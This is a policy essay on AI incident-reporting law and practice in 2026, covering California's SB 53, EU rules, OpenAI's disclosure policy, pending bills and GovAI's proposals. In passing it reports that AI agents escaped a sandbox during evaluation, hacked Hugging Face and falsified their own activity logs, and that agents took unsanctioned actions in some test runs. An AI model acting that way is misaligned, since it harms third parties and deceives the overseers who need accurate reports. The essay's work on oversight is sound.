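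After a train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight railways said they would all join the federal program that lets workers report close calls confidentially. Talks then stalled because the railways wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some cases. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed, began a limited trial with about 1,000 workers in 2024.

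These systems mainly protect individuals, who rarely control a safety budget. Giving an AI developer the same immunity would have a different effect, because the developer decides how much to spend on safety. If reporting costs nothing and fines are the only reason to take care, the developer reports all its incidents and prevents none, as the top row of the table of fines shows. Giving immunity to employees who report and a reduced penalty to the company would preserve more of the incentive to prevent incidents.

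### What Cruise's silence cost

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety agency, and its first reports left out the dragging. Staff also played officials a video in meetings, expecting them to see the dragging for themselves. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, internet problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and staff didn't mention the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

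California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal agency and a $500,000 criminal fine. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise couldn't run its service without permits or regulators' trust. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff that December, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later.

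The case suggests that the power to take away a permit can deter concealment more than a fine can, although the crash alone might have led to a suspension, and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for withdrawing. AI developers in the United States generally don't need a permit to train or test a model. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Mowshowitz calculated for July to September 2026.

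### The AI rules in December 2026

The United States has no general requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on data breaches. The SEC's rule covers incidents that affect a company's own systems or data, so even after Anthropic goes public, it wouldn't necessarily have to disclose under that rule that its agent had broken into someone else's systems.

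The table summarises the main rules written for AI, along with OpenAI's own policy.

| Rules | Status | Near misses | Internal testing | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly not | Yes if someone is hurt, otherwise very limited | State officials, who may share them with other authorities |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, though signing the code is voluntary | Not generally | Uncertain | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
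| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Mostly not | Similar to California | A state office |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | NIST and the NSA, affected parties and sometimes the public |
| OpenAI's disclosure policy | Voluntary | Yes, if OpenAI considers them worth disclosing | Yes | The public |

Illinois has also passed a law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as the inspiration for the other two. The research group GovAI recommends adding near misses and internal failures to state-level rules in general, so Illinois's law probably doesn't fully cover them either.

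New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. Shorter deadlines help victims and other developers protect themselves, but a developer will know less about the cause after three days than after 15.

A developer that has signed Europe's code of practice must send a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with each other.

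Incident reporting rules are still uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Why California didn't count the Hugging Face breach

The incident that most alarmed the public in 2026 was not covered by the country's first law on such incidents. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow and the office did not specify in either statement which condition the breach failed to meet.

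The most obvious reason is the lack of physical harm. SB 53 covers the loss of control or theft of a model if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents at Hugging Face hurt nobody, and no one has suggested they caused damage on that scale. Legislators deliberately made the law this narrow. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists a change under which some kinds of incident would count only if they caused harm.

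A model that deceives its developer can be reportable without hurting anyone. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. I find this explanation less convincing, because the law excludes tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill. The agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. To be reportable, that deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and officials may have decided that it didn't.

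Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required the breach to be reported. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was defending his own bill while running for Congress, but the veto did delay any duty to report by at least a year.

A regulator that relied on SB 53 reports would have no record of the breach, even if every developer obeyed the law. The probability of reporting such an incident is zero by definition, and better monitoring can't raise it.

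Outsiders can't easily check whether developers obey the law. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and companies can have trade secrets removed from the versions legislators see. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The statute (Counsel Stack) also requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor a summary report, but the first isn't due until 2027. Until then, the law can pressure developers mainly through the state, because customers, insurers and victims don't know what the reports contain.

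Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries cover forecasts of risk, so a developer could submit one without mentioning a near miss.

### Wider rules that nobody has to follow

The federal practices of October 2026 cover most of what SB 53 leaves out, because they include near misses and apply to training and evaluation as well as use. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should first make any legally required reports, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about other incidents and near misses. The reports should cover why the agent acted as it did and which systems it reached. Developers should also notify anyone whose systems an agent exploited on the way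 to its target.

National Law Review expects courts, insurers and customers to use voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a developer that ignored the practices could find it harder to defend itself after an accident, so it would have a reason to spend money on following them now. The White House also wants a more direct system. Hoefer reports that its task force has put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

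OpenAI announced its own deadlines for disclosing safety incidents in September. It promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can refer a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues disagree.

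Complex cases, which will generally include those that involve third parties, follow a slower track. The Hugging Face breach would presumably have been one of them. So the policy sets the firmest deadlines for incidents inside OpenAI and the loosest for those in which outsiders have the most to lose. OpenAI says it may publish a notice before it finishes investigating, which would help, but it hasn't promised to every time. The company also decides which cases to disclose and can change the policy at any time.

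Developers can also share warnings privately. Several of the largest agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but details of how the agreement works were unclear, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Private sharing could let each company learn from its rivals' failures without adding to public pressure on any of them.

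### Pending bills

Several proposals would require wider reporting. A panel that Newsom appointed recommended in November that California cover more kinds of incident and shorten its reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also suggested that the state, not the developers, should choose each company's auditor. An auditor at METR had told legislators about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

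The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

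Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. It would also override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Whether governments would hear about more incidents depends on how the final text defines a major incident. A framework from Sen. Maria Cantwell is more explicit. The incidents it would cover include loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

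Other bills would let victims sue the developers of agents that hack them. Incidents would then cost developers more, which would give them more reason to prevent incidents but also more reason to hide them, unless the penalties for concealment were strengthened too. Congress would do better to consider liability and reporting together. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

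### What GovAI proposes, and the objections

GovAI's policy brief makes seven proposals. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. They would have to keep specified data and make their agents easier to identify. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Governments would test safe harbours, which legally protect developers that report early and candidly. Developers would also have to plan repairs and share the lessons, and regulators would check that the repairs were made.

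Most of these measures fit the economics of self-reporting well. Better records and identifiable agents make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered, while a safe harbour reduces the penalty for reporting one. Either change strengthens the incentive to report, and the two should work better together.

One objection is that handling so many reports would take too much work. The UK AI Security Institute saw unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs when it gave agents internet access. At that rate, a developer with a million runs would have 82,000 to report. Ordinary runs are probably much safer, but the total could still be large, and a regulator might miss one serious report among thousands of trivial ones. NASA handles a similar number of aviation reports by screening them all and analysing only some in depth. AI regulators could ask for totals of minor events and full reports only of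 events that could have been severe. They would also need the number of runs to turn the totals into rates.

Legal exposure is the harder problem. The federal practices ask developers to preserve agents' reasoning and the actions that safeguards blocked, but National Law Review notes that they don't address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It suggests carrying out investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That may protect the company but make it harder to learn from incidents. When Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to cyberattacks for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), they found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations or a final report in writing, which may leave the engineers who have to prevent further attacks without a clear account of what happened.

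Safe harbours would reduce the need for such secrecy. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends combining them with penalties for deliberate or negligent misreporting, which is close to what Kaplow and Shavell's analysis suggests. One objection is that victims shouldn't lose their right to compensation because a developer reported an incident. American aviation law partly addresses this by keeping the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, while still letting victims sue and prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would protect the incident analysis and let victims sue, but it would work less well if the developer held all the other evidence, as it often would.

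CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes accepting reports from the public and creating an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. Developers can't suppress outside reports, and investigators could compare them with a developer's own reports to estimate roughly how much it leaves out.

The requirement to plan repairs affects spending most directly. Hospitals in the inspector general's first study changed a policy after only five of the 40 harmful events they had recorded, so a duty to report can easily produce reports without changes. A regulator that checked each repair could also ask how much money, staff and computing power it took and how much delay it caused. Developers might exaggerate these figures to look responsible, but an auditor could compare them with payroll and computing records.
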